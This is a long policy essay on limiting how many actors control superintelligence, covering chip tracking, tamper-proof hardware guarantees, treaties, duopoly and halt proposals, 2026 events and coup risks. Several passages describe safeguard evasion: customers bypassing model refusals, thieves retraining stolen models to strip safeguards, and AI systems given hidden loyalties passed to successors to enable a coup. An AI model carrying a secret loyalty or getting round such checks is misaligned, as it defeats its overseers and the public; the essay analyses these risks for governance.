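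The world has the equivalent of about 20 million H100 chips, so losing track of even 1 per cent would leave 200,000 unaccounted for. That is too few for a project that needs a million chips but enough for two that need 100,000 each. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, therefore proposes that governments find existing chips as well as track new ones. Governments would combine sales records, compulsory reporting, data on electricity use, spying and tips from employees.

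### Guarding the weights and the models in use

Tracking chips would do less to stop a newcomer with stolen weights, who needs far fewer chips than someone training a model. Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to limit access to the few employees who need it, vet new staff more thoroughly, and take simple precautions such as closing the blinds during internal presentations. Governments would help by telling firms what they know about hackers' methods.

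These measures are meant to stop terrorists and employees who might publish a model on principle. Hendrycks and colleagues think it implausible that a developer could keep out the most capable states. Trying would take years and drive away foreign researchers, and Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies. This level of security might prevent a cult from becoming a controller, but it would not prevent China from stealing an American superintelligence, or the United States from stealing a Chinese one.

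They also propose an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. Publishing a model's weights once could create more new controllers than years of theft would.

Safeguards on deployed models restrict customers but do almost nothing to limit the number of controllers. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and add "circuit breakers", which interrupt the model when its internal processing involves weapons. They can also check customers' identities and give a verified virologist more freedom than an anonymous user. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, some systems have withstood tens of thousands of attempts to bypass such safeguards. But a customer who bypasses them is still only a user, and someone who steals the model can retrain it to remove them.

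### Checking what the chips are doing

A government may know where a million chips are but not whether they are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a new superintelligence. Engineers usually measure the size of a training run by the number of calculations it takes, so an agreement could limit that number. The difficulty is proving that a run stayed below the limit without showing a rival how the model works.

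Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose building inspection into the hardware. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second chip, the "guarantee processor", which could read all data entering and leaving the AI chip. These processors would sign records of their chips' work and combine them. A government could then prove that it had trained a model with fewer than the agreed number of calculations, without revealing the exact number or anything else about the model. If anyone opened the enclosure, the device would erase its secret signing key and could also destroy the AI chip.

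The processor could enforce rules as well as report. For example, it might stop a training run that exceeded the limit, or block the chip if the owner had not installed an approved update for three months.

Governments would have to trust whoever made the device. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests putting two processors in each device, one from each rival bloc, and having the device lock if their outputs differ. It also suggests having each bloc build the enclosures for the other's chips, which would give each bloc good reason to make them hard to open.

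Inspectors could also take one finished device in every thousand at random and examine it closely. If somebody had slipped 1,000 doctored devices into production, the chance of catching at least one would be

1 − 0.999^1000,

or about 63 per cent. For ten doctored devices it would be only 1 per cent. Secretly training a large model takes thousands of chips, so sampling gives some protection against that. But Aarne and Petrie note that a thief may need to compromise only one device to extract a powerful model, and sampling would almost certainly miss it.

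A government could also cheat by falsely reporting that some of its chips had gone missing, and its rivals might never be able to prove that it was lying. Chips that stop working without a regularly renewed licence would help, since the rivals could agree to refuse licences for the missing chips.

### Whether hardware could reassure a rival

Aarne and Petrie consider how these devices might prevent the sudden shift in power that, according to Fearon, can make a declining government fight. The simplest option is to cap the size of training runs. This would slow the leader, but better methods would keep making models more capable, and the country with the most chips could run the most AI researchers to find those methods. A cap on each country's total compute would limit that advantage, and governments could check it by tracking chips, without special hardware.

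A leader could also share its best model by installing it on sealed devices in a rival's territory. The rival could use the model privately and the leader could not withdraw it, but the rival could not copy the weights or remove the safeguards. The rival would gain much of what a controller has, except the ability to make the system do things its safeguards forbid.

A third possibility is a mutual veto, in which each bloc could shut down much of the others' compute by withholding licences. Aarne and Petrie don't expect governments to use it often. Its purpose is to give a country that is falling behind enough leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology.

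A leading state would probably prefer to promise only that it would not threaten other states' sovereignty, for instance by developing weapons that could undermine a rival's nuclear deterrent. It could then keep its lead in everything else. A treaty can list known weapons, such as missile defences, but not those that a superintelligence has yet to invent. By the time such a weapon appeared, the rival might be too weak to insist on a ban, so it has good reason to demand limits on the leader's AI while it can still bargain.

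Aarne and Petrie also offer a rough model of when governments would keep to an agreement. In one case, winning the race is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the present balance, and a government that breaks the agreement first has a 75 per cent chance of winning. They find that even a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe could persuade both sides to stay in the agreement.

The result depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. Suppose the present balance is worth 1, losing the race 0 and a catastrophe −1. If c is the chance of a catastrophe, breaking the agreement is worth

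(1 − c) × 0.75 × 1.5 − c.

At 10 per cent this comes to 0.91, so both governments stay. At 5 per cent it is 1.02, so both have a slight reason to leave. Reliable obedience would lower c, so it could make the agreement less stable unless the remaining danger of war and misuse was large enough.

Aarne and Petrie think devices that only report would probably support a more stable agreement than devices that enforce rules. A government could stop reporting at any moment, but its rivals would notice and could abandon the agreement at the same time. Enforced rules are harder to abandon suddenly, but a government that secretly found a way around them could race while its rivals' chips still held them back.

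### The nuclear precedent

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, five states that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire any and to accept inspections of their nuclear material. In return, they could have nuclear power and other peaceful nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency carries out the inspections and treats about 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb.

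The treaty did not work by itself. American protection gave West Germany and Japan less need for their own weapons, and in the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their programmes. Exporting countries agreed to restrict sales of sensitive equipment, and some states that kept pursuing weapons faced sanctions. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian centrifuges, and in 2025 the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites.

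In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The difference is large, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its enforcers don't explain all of it, because some countries would have gone without the weapons anyway.

Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea joined but announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. South Africa secretly built six bombs, then dismantled them before joining in 1991. Outsiders strongly suspected all of these programmes before they were complete, but stopping them would have meant punishing a friend or risking a war. The United States needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, and North Korea could have shelled Seoul. American leaders also seriously considered crippling China's programme in the early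 1960s, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, but let it go ahead. These cases suggest that detecting a new controller may be easier than finding a government willing to stop it.

AI resembles the nuclear case in two ways. Advanced chips, like enriched uranium, are scarce and hard to make, and nearly all of them come from one company's factories. A large data centre is also at least as conspicuous as an enrichment plant, since it can use as much electricity as a city.

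Other features of nuclear controls don't carry over to superintelligence. Stolen plutonium is missing from the inventory, but a thief can copy a superintelligence's weights onto a portable drive and leave the original in place. Inspectors can measure uranium enrichment, which is usually 3 to 5 per cent for power stations and about 90 per cent for bombs, whereas the same chips can be used to train a superintelligence and to answer customers' questions. The compute needed to reach a given level of AI also falls every year, while a bomb needs about as much plutonium as it did decades ago.

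The excluded states would also have more to lose than they did in 1970. A country without nuclear weapons can still have a strong economy and a capable army, but a country without a superintelligence might fall behind in both. Promises of protection may not reassure it. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s after Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders, and Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022.

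### A duopoly of the United States and China

Herd proposes something close to a new Non-Proliferation Treaty in *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*. He expects governments to take control of AGI once they recognise its military importance, which they could do without nationalising the developers. Officials could begin by visiting each firm and politely asking to follow its progress, with existing laws on exporting military technology as an unspoken threat, and take formal control later. This would reduce several possible controllers in one country to one.

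The American and Chinese governments could then cooperate to keep everyone else out, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons. They would offer other countries a share of the wealth from AGI. Countries that tried to build their own AGI would face AI-aided surveillance, hacking and perhaps precise military strikes. Herd thinks the two powers' lead in weapons and intelligence technology could make such a treaty enforceable, depending on how much force and loss of privacy the rest of the world would tolerate.

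Herd sees an advantage in having fewer owners, and thinks governments are usually more patient than companies. But government control could turn a race between firms into a race between hostile states, and give enormous power to anyone who captured one of the few systems. He is undecided about whether to encourage government control and says it "may be the best of a bad set of options". His account of American law is the weakest part of the argument, since he is not a lawyer and relied on AI models for much of it.

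The excluded countries would have to trust two governments that no longer needed anything from them. Herd suggests that sharing would be easy if wealth were growing exponentially. It might be, but the two could still cut off payments once nobody could challenge them. Russia, India, Britain and France also have nuclear weapons, so the duopoly could not safely bomb their data centres. It would probably have to offer them generous terms or admit them. If it admitted every country it could not coerce, it would soon have about six members.

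Herd accepts that nonproliferation would be harder if AGI turned out to need little compute, and that it would work only if the governments began early enough. He expects enforcement to become easier as the enforcers' own AI improves. Better AI would help them find small projects, but a country they had missed for a year might by then have its own superintelligence to help it hide.

### A deterrence regime with several members

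Hendrycks and colleagues reject a monopoly because rivals would detect the attempt. Satellites would easily spot a secret American project in the desert, and China would not wait for it to succeed. Their alternative begins with MAIM, under which states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. Over time, inspections would replace some of the spying, and jointly controlled off-switches some of the sabotage.

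Every member would be an enforcer, so the regime would not depend on the honesty of one or two governments. Each member's power would depend on how the off-switch worked. If a chip needed a licence from every bloc to run, any one of them could shut down all the others. This would protect the weak from the strong but also allow blackmail. If a licence from any one bloc were enough, the members could shut down a dangerous project only if they all refused it a licence, so a state with one loyal ally could ignore the rest.

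The regime offers less to countries outside it. Hendrycks and colleagues propose nonproliferation for these countries, and justify it mainly by the threat from terrorists and "small pariah states". They argue that even enemies can cooperate on this, as when the United States helped Russia secure its uranium and chemical weapons after the Soviet Union collapsed. No government wants terrorists to have a superintelligence, but Brazil or Indonesia would have less reason to accept rules that treated them as a danger while the largest powers kept their own systems. These countries might accept if the members gave them access to sealed models or a vote on new training runs.

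An off-switch works only on chips that contain one, and saboteurs can attack only a site they have found. Both methods suit a project with a million chips, but the members would have to search for a project with only a thousand, and a state too weak to threaten its neighbours openly could still build a project that small unnoticed.

### A halt before superintelligence

MIRI's plan, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would keep the number of controllers at zero. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned any training run of more than 10^24 calculations. Runs above 10^22 would need approval and monitoring. Some existing models already exceed the higher limit, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24. People could keep using today's AI, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

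Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. If each chip performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, 16 of them would take about five years to reach the higher limit and 18 days to reach the lower one.

The two powers would initially govern the agreement together, and each would check the other independently. Other countries that joined could receive security promises and access to AI infrastructure. Those that refused would face export controls and sanctions, and the coalition might take stronger measures to stop any of them that worked towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped as well but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

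Excluded countries would have less reason to resent a halt than a duopoly, because the two strongest powers would give up superintelligence too. But everyone would also lose its benefits, perhaps for decades. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that great powers would accept this, because their armed forces want the capabilities that a moratorium would ban. They also argue that without verification each side would assume the other was cheating. The MIRI plan addresses the verification problem better than it addresses military demand.

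Scher and colleagues propose a halt mainly because they fear that nobody could control a superintelligence, so a halt would be harder to sustain if superintelligence were obedient. They add that even if engineers solved alignment quickly, misuse, mass unemployment and concentrated power would take years to deal with.

Training methods that need less computation would undermine the limits. If the computation needed fell threefold a year, a model that takes 10^24 calculations today would take 10^22 after about four years, and anyone with 16 chips could then train it in 18 days without telling anybody. The plan would therefore also ban research that makes general AI more capable or helps people avoid detection. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people are likely to have the skills for this research, so governments could interview them and encourage whistleblowers. A ban might slow progress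 considerably, but a single discovery as important as the Transformer could still do a great deal of damage.

### Surveillance when training becomes cheap

All these arrangements are least intrusive when building a superintelligence takes a lot of computing power. If it took a million H100s, inspectors would need to watch only the largest data centres. If the requirement then fell threefold a year, 16 H100s would be enough after about ten years. If it fell sixteenfold a year, the median rate for developers who are catching up, 16 would be enough after about four years.

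By then, inspectors would have to look inside ordinary offices and homes. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be morally undesirable in any case. In his paper on the vulnerable world, Bostrom imagines an extreme form of surveillance in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and software alerts officials to suspicious behaviour. A few years ago, no government could have afforded enough people to review so many recordings, but superintelligences could do it easily.

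Flexible hardware guarantees could protect privacy better, because a data centre's owner would always know what the device was proving and could refuse to prove anything more. Aarne and Petrie want the enforcement features only on specialised AI chips, never on personal devices, and suggest leaving small clusters free to run anything. Exempting small clusters is a sensible safeguard as long as they can't train anything catastrophic. Once they can, governments will have to remove the exemption or accept the risk.

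They could instead monitor the equipment needed to make weapons. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting guarantee processors in machines that make DNA, to block them from producing parts of pathogens known to be dangerous. This would intrude on laboratories but not on everyone with a computer. However, it wouldn't limit the number of controllers, and it would protect people only from weapons already on the list of banned pathogens.

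### The measures of 2026

As of December 2026, American restrictions on chip exports were the measure most likely to limit the number of controllers. On 16 November the United States announced that exporters would need licences to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule was meant to stop Chinese firms from using the chips through data centres in other countries. China opposed it, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports.

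The controls are partial. The United States lets Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under licence, and Trump has said that the more advanced Blackwell chips might follow in two or three years. The November rule also exempts companies headquartered in the United States. It may therefore slow China and make the five countries more dependent on American firms, but it does not reduce the number of American developers that could become controllers.

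Some AI firms limit who can use the strongest cyber capabilities, as Anthropic does with its Mythos model. In September OpenAI likewise said it would give only a small group of testers full access to GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Both firms keep the weights, so their restrictions also preserve their own control.

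The White House accord of 29 September, which Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each firm. The Associated Press describes it as self-policing in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), and the firms can ignore it without breaking the law. The accord does not directly limit either number, but better internal controls might make theft less likely, which would help keep the number of controllers down.

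The United States and China also agreed in September to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and promised a meeting by November. China's statement called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (quoted in ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Before Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides would advance the dialogue there. The dialogue's aims included sharing good methods for testing advanced models and keeping human judgement in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

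Bessent said after the talks that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Even if both governments honoured it, it would limit how they used their systems and leave other countries free to build their own.

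Neither the American nor the Chinese government has publicly proposed a duopoly or a halt. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called in November for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, but Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They had not settled their dispute over chips, and any joint effort to keep other countries from acquiring superintelligence would have to begin with an agreement on who could buy chips.

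## Whether a small group would last, and what it would cost everyone else

Even if the existing controllers kept everyone else out, their group could change from within. One member might outgrow the rest, several might merge, or a faction might seize one member's superintelligence. The evidence on these possibilities consists of arguments, simple growth models and the history of coups. Billions of people outside the group would have to live with the result.

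### When one member outgrows the rest

A controller might come to dominate the others without attacking them. Economies have recently grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same rate, one that starts eight times as large stays eight times as large. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers how AI might break this pattern. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI.)

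A country could build obedient machines, use them to raise its output, and spend the extra output on still more machines. Growth would then speed up as the economy got larger. Forethought represents this with a formula for output after t years:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is the country's starting output and k is a constant. If k is 0.01, an economy that starts at 2 grows by 2 per cent a year at first, and one that starts at 1 grows by 1 per cent. The larger economy is three times the size of the smaller after 25 years, six times after 40 and 51 times after 49. By year 49 the larger economy has grown fiftyfold, while the smaller one has not quite doubled. The formula gives the larger economy infinite output in year 50, so physical limits would have to end this pattern of growth before then.

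The smaller controllers could respond by trading with one another and growing as a single economy, so the leader would need more than half of the world's output to outgrow them. The United States has about a quarter. Britain's share rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. Cutting off trade would be expensive, because no country makes everything it needs, but an economy that could double in weeks would soon recover.

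The most serious doubt is whether the leader could keep its technology to itself. Countries that are behind can copy inventions, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. If American firms had the best AI, they would compete to sell its services to German manufacturers, who already have factories and skilled workers, and many of the resulting robots would be in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid some of its firms' most profitable sales. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leader could outgrow the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort. An alliance determined to leave authoritarian rivals behind might make that effort, as might a small group that had seized power.

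A commenter on the forum version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expected far fewer leaks once AI systems had replaced a company's staff, because spies would have no human employees to recruit. They also thought that even a small nation could outgrow everyone else if it had a long enough head start in recursive self-improvement and nobody attacked or embargoed it. But a rival that expected to fall hopelessly behind would have good reason to attack early.

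If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would still deter the owner of a superintelligence, members that have them could refuse the leader's orders. The weapons would protect them less in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a leader that claimed the rest while it was ahead could make a temporary advantage permanent, even if its rivals remained independent on Earth.

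A coalition that tried to outgrow the others would set a precedent that could be used against its own members. In Forethought's example, 51 of 100 equal parties shut out the other 49, and then 26 of the 51 do the same to the remaining 25. With nine equal controllers, the group could shrink to five, then three, then two. Controllers who foresaw this might refuse to join the first coalition. Forethought thinks a shared ideology could overcome their fear, and the problem does not arise if the leader is a single country whose government can stop its own regions from breaking away.

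### Merging instead of fighting

In the forum discussion of a hundred controllers, the participant who expected a merger thought each party would get a share that reflected its power. On this view, one bargain could settle everything because parties able to modify themselves could decide once and for all how they would behave.

Suppose two controllers are contesting a future worth 100 to each, and the stronger has a 90 per cent chance of winning a war. If the war destroyed a fifth of that value, the stronger could expect 72 from fighting and the weaker 8. Both would do better with any merger that gave the stronger between 72 and 92 and the weaker the rest.

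Herd replied that the strongest controller might still prefer to take everything. A controller who cares mainly about the distant future may regard a terrible war as a brief setback. If the war destroyed only 1 per cent of what both sides valued, the stronger side could expect about 89 per cent of the original value from fighting and the weaker side about 10 per cent, so they would gain almost nothing by negotiating. Herd also doubted that the parties could check each other's promises by exchanging their systems' code, because a large neural network's behaviour is too hard to predict.

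The other participant agreed that one party might dominate a merger, but thought it very unlikely that people care more about owning the whole future than about near-term deaths. That is probably true of most people, but a single controller who cared more about owning the future could start a war.

Controllers could also share a single system and keep their separate governments. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note its publisher calls work in progress, explains how a shared project might become a world government by default. The project's board would decide what its AI should do, and if self-improvement quickly produced a superintelligence, the board might be able to disarm every other military power or stop anyone else from building a rival. This would require progress to be fast, sustained and concentrated in one project. Other countries might prevent it by threatening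 war or withholding essential chip-making equipment until they received a copy of the model.

Forethought thinks this outcome, if it is a serious possibility, strengthens the case for a project governed by a coalition of democracies under temporary rules. Members would have fixed, weighted votes. If votes depended on population, a country could seize control by creating digital citizens or by using artificial wombs and robot carers to add people. If every country had one vote, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. Fixed weights avoid both problems but could become very unfair as populations changed. Countries outside the project would receive major benefits and credible assurances that it would respect their sovereignty.

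Several governments founded Intelsat to own a global satellite communications system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* treats it as proof that countries can jointly build a technology of commercial and strategic importance. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes a similar project for AGI, partly so that no single country would control superintelligence. But the United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, and Forethought says in its introduction to the series that it deliberately limited other countries' influence so that the United States could make the daily decisions.

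That makes American participation more likely, but it undermines shared control. If a simple majority can direct the system, the United States controls it and its partners only hold a stake. To share control, the partners would need a veto over important orders and some way to stop the United States from taking the weights and leaving.

### Seizure from within

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, according to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Some needed only a few battalions because the rest of the army stayed out. But every ruler so far has depended on soldiers, officials and workers who might refuse an order. If obedient machines replaced them, a ruler would need only to control the machines.

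Forethought describes several ways a person or small group could gain control of an army. During a crisis, a head of state might insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, without anyone specifying what they should do if an order is illegal. The head of an AI company might tell its systems to build a hidden loyalty into their successors, which would pass it on until it reached the army's systems. A few officials with sole access to the best hacking abilities might take over robots the army already used. Reliable obedience would prevent none of this. A secretly loyal system, for example, reliably obeys someone its owners don't know about.

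Seizing power is easiest if machines have replaced the people who could resist and only a few people can use the most capable systems. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a 2026 forum post, argues that stronger hacking abilities also reduce the number of people who must cooperate to disrupt a political system. Several equally capable AI projects could check one another's work, and an army could buy from more than one of them. With a single project, outsiders might lack the skill to find a hidden loyalty in its AI. Merging projects may therefore make war between controllers less likely but a coup inside the remaining project more likely.

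The main reason to doubt that such a seizure would happen is that mature democracies almost never have coups and would be on guard against this one. Forethought believes safeguards could make the risk very low if work on them starts early. People who would seize power given an easy opportunity may not look for one. If engineers know how to make a superintelligence obey, they may also know how to check whom it obeys.

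But the safeguards would have to last as long as the group did, and a determined leader could remove some of them. If each of five controllers had a 1 per cent chance each year of a successful seizure of power (an invented figure), the chance of at least one in fifty years would be about 92 per cent. After a seizure there would still be five controllers, but one would be someone who had taken power by force. Herd's fear that the most ruthless controller will attack first would then be harder to dismiss.

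### Whether concentrated control would be tolerable

The forum post that defends concentrated power as protection against offence-dominant weapons also argues that most people might live well under it. Its author expects superintelligence to make goods so cheap that a few generous controllers could support everyone. Most people, unlike an AI with no interest in human beings, have at least a slight preference for helping others, and that might be enough.

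One generous controller could plausibly afford to support everyone if the economy grew enough. If world output rose a thousandfold from roughly $120 trillion a year, paying eight billion people $100,000 each a year would cost $800 trillion, which is nearly seven times today's output but less than 1 per cent of the new total. If ten controllers had equal shares and only one was generous, the payments would take about 7 per cent of its income.

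One objection is that selfish controllers would spend that money on growth or weapons and eventually overpower the generous one. The post argues that a generous controller could threaten to retaliate with weapons that nobody can stop, as North Korea deters the United States. This threat might protect the controller's own territory. It is less convincing as protection for people elsewhere, because a controller who cares about them would hesitate to start a war that might kill them, and a selfish rival could guess this. A related essay, Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, raises the concern that groups with different values will bargain by making threats. If they carried out some of those threats, the future could be worse than no future at all.

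Ordinary people would also have no remedy if the payments stopped. Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours points out that strikes and uprisings would have little force if machines did all the work and fighting. Governments now have a selfish reason to keep citizens healthy and productive, because citizens pay taxes. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* compares a government funded by AI to one funded by oil, which can neglect its people without losing its income. People who received $100,000 a year would be rich, but they would depend completely on whoever paid them.

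It is also unclear why the controllers would be generous. Hadshar thinks that people willing to seize power are likely to have other bad traits, and that well-meaning rulers may change once nobody can remove them. She allows that some might take power reluctantly because the alternatives looked worse. A completely secure ruler would also have less reason to censor people or torture opponents, but might still do so out of spite or fanaticism.

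The abundance argument becomes weaker as the group gets smaller, because a smaller group is less likely to include a controller that is generous enough. If each of five controllers had an independent one in five chance of being generous enough, the group would include at least one such controller about 67 per cent of the time. If the chance were one in twenty, the figure would be about 23 per cent. However, a smaller group is also less likely to go to war.

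Even generous controllers might make their own opinions permanent. An obedient system could go on enforcing a dictator's wishes after the dictator dies. Hadshar asks readers to imagine that the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians had become permanent policy. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) starts from the view that, without serious and coordinated efforts, only a narrow range of likely futures would achieve most of the possible good. If that is right, a world where everyone is comfortable could still fall far short of what it might have been.

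*The value of moral diversity*, a forum post, tries to estimate how many people should hold power if the aim is to get close to the best possible future. Its simple models suggest 10,000 to a million, assuming those people differ from one another as much as randomly chosen people do, and its author suspects the best number is higher. A larger group is more likely to include rare moral views. If one person in a hundred holds a view that later proves important, five randomly chosen rulers have about a 95 per cent chance of including nobody who holds it, while 10,000 would include about a hundred.

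Hadshar thinks these dangers make extreme concentration of power a catastrophe in its own right. Nearly everyone would lose any meaningful say over the future, and a few people could commit atrocities without needing public support. The Khmer Rouge killed a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. A Vietnamese invasion ended that regime, but if one group controlled the whole world, nobody outside it could intervene. Hadshar is less confident in her specific arguments than in the ordinary intuition that handing the future to a handful of people is wrong.

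Hadshar's opponents can reply that people with no political power are still better off than people killed by an engineered disease. A commenter on her profile makes this comparison, while accepting that concentrated control might prevent further moral progress. If wide access would lead to mass death, this is a good argument for restricting it, but it doesn't show that the people who restrict it should answer to nobody. Hadshar grants that concentrated power could reduce the risks of war and misuse, but she thinks regulation, international agreements and better safeguards might manage those risks without a dictatorship. The struggle to become the sole ruler could itself make war more likely.

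### Widening the say without adding controllers

A government could give citizens influence over its superintelligence without giving each of them their own, so the number of controllers would stay the same. The commenter on Hadshar's profile suggests that the American Congress could vote on the system's priorities, or that the system could consult a digital representative of each voter.

Voting works best for broad aims, such as how much to spend on medicine or which weapons to ban. Legislators could not vote on each of the millions of decisions a superintelligence might make in a day, and events might move too quickly for elections to matter. Legislators would probably rely on AI advice to understand what they were voting on, and if the executive controlled that AI, the executive could influence the vote without breaking any rule. A legislature would need its own AI advisers, preferably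 from a different developer than the executive's.

Vetoes could limit the most dangerous orders. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* suggests that several senior officials should have to approve any order to a large force of military robots, and that a court could block unlawful ones. If four of seven officials must approve an order, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of supporting a coup, the chance that at least four support it is about 0.3 per cent. But a president who appoints all seven can choose loyal ones. Requiring unanimity would make a coup harder, but it would also let one frightened or bribed official block a necessary defence.

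Designers could also build limits into the system. Forethought wants AI systems to follow the law, refuse to insert secret loyalties, and alert independent people if someone asks for help with a coup. It also mentions a possible ban on using autonomous weapons against a country's own citizens. But laws are often ambiguous, especially in a constitutional crisis, and a ruler may be able to change them legally. A few people inside AI companies currently make many of these design choices. The philosopher William MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that the character they give their systems could affect how concentrated power becomes.

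Guaranteed access to a capable system would give people outside the government some of the same help as people inside it. Forethought recommends sharing strategic advice widely, including with opposition parties and foreign governments, while keeping military abilities under the supervision of several public bodies. An opposition party could then ask the system whether an emergency decree was a cover for a coup. This would check the government's power only if the government couldn't withdraw access when the party needed it.

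A system with these restrictions may still be intent-aligned, depending on whose intentions count. If a president orders it to dissolve the legislature and it refuses because the legislature has not consented, it could be following the intentions of the state as its constitution defines them. In Christiano's terms, H would be the state instead of the president. But if the president, the legislature and the courts all order it to fire on a peaceful crowd and it refuses because of a built-in ban, it is acting on a value instead of carrying out its controller's wishes.

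Whether the ban survives depends on who can retrain the system. If the three branches can remove the ban together, they still control the system and the ban only slows them down. If nobody can remove it, the state permanently gives up some control and cannot correct any mistake in the ban. If seven officials could retrain the system in secret, the public's votes and vetoes would be worthless, so changing the system needs at least as many checks as giving it orders.

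### A small group as a stage

Herd doesn't expect a small group of controllers to be safe indefinitely. He hopes the first people to discuss world politics with a superhuman AGI will understand the danger, declare a global moratorium on further AGI projects, and use their systems to enforce it with as little force as possible. They would share the benefits widely so that other governments would agree, at least on paper. They would then use their obedient systems to work out how to build a value-aligned superintelligence and let it act independently, before someone ruthless took control and created a permanent dictatorship.

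*AGI and World Government* proposes a similar idea, temporary rules that the members would agree in advance to renegotiate after a fixed number of years. Forethought argues that designing a good world government is very hard, and that people would do it better after more thought and with help from advanced AI. Unlike Herd's plan, the temporary rules would not require members to hand power to a machine.

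Controllers have much more reason to begin Herd's plan than to finish it, because the moratorium protects their position and the handover to a value-aligned system ends it. If they like power as much as Herd thinks, they may keep finding reasons to delay the handover. Some of these reasons will sound sensible, for example that the system might need another year of testing or that a rival might be cheating. After a successful moratorium, nobody outside the group would be strong enough to make them hand over control.

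The controllers would also have to agree on what "value-aligned" meant. A system that acted on American ideas of liberty might look to China like an American bid for world domination, and China might attack to stop its launch. The controllers might never fully agree, but launching too early could be worse than waiting, because an independent superintelligence with slightly wrong values might not let anyone correct it.

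Controllers still have some reasons to give up power. Each has to fear the others and a coup at home, and an ageing ruler may not trust their successor. They might prefer a system that treated everyone reasonably well to a long future of such risks. Forethought argues that even powerful leaders have reason to support safeguards against coups while they don't know who will be able to seize power. The best time to agree on a handover would therefore be before anyone had a superintelligence. The agreement would be more credible if each member could shut down the systems of any other that ignored the handover deadline, although members could also use that power for blackmail.

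Intelsat is a modest precedent for a dominant country giving up some of its control. It began in 1964 under interim agreements that gave the United States a dominant position, and the permanent agreements that replaced them in 1973 reduced American control. But the United States could give up control of a satellite network and remain a superpower, while a government that gave up its superintelligence would have to trust the new system, or the other governments, with its survival.
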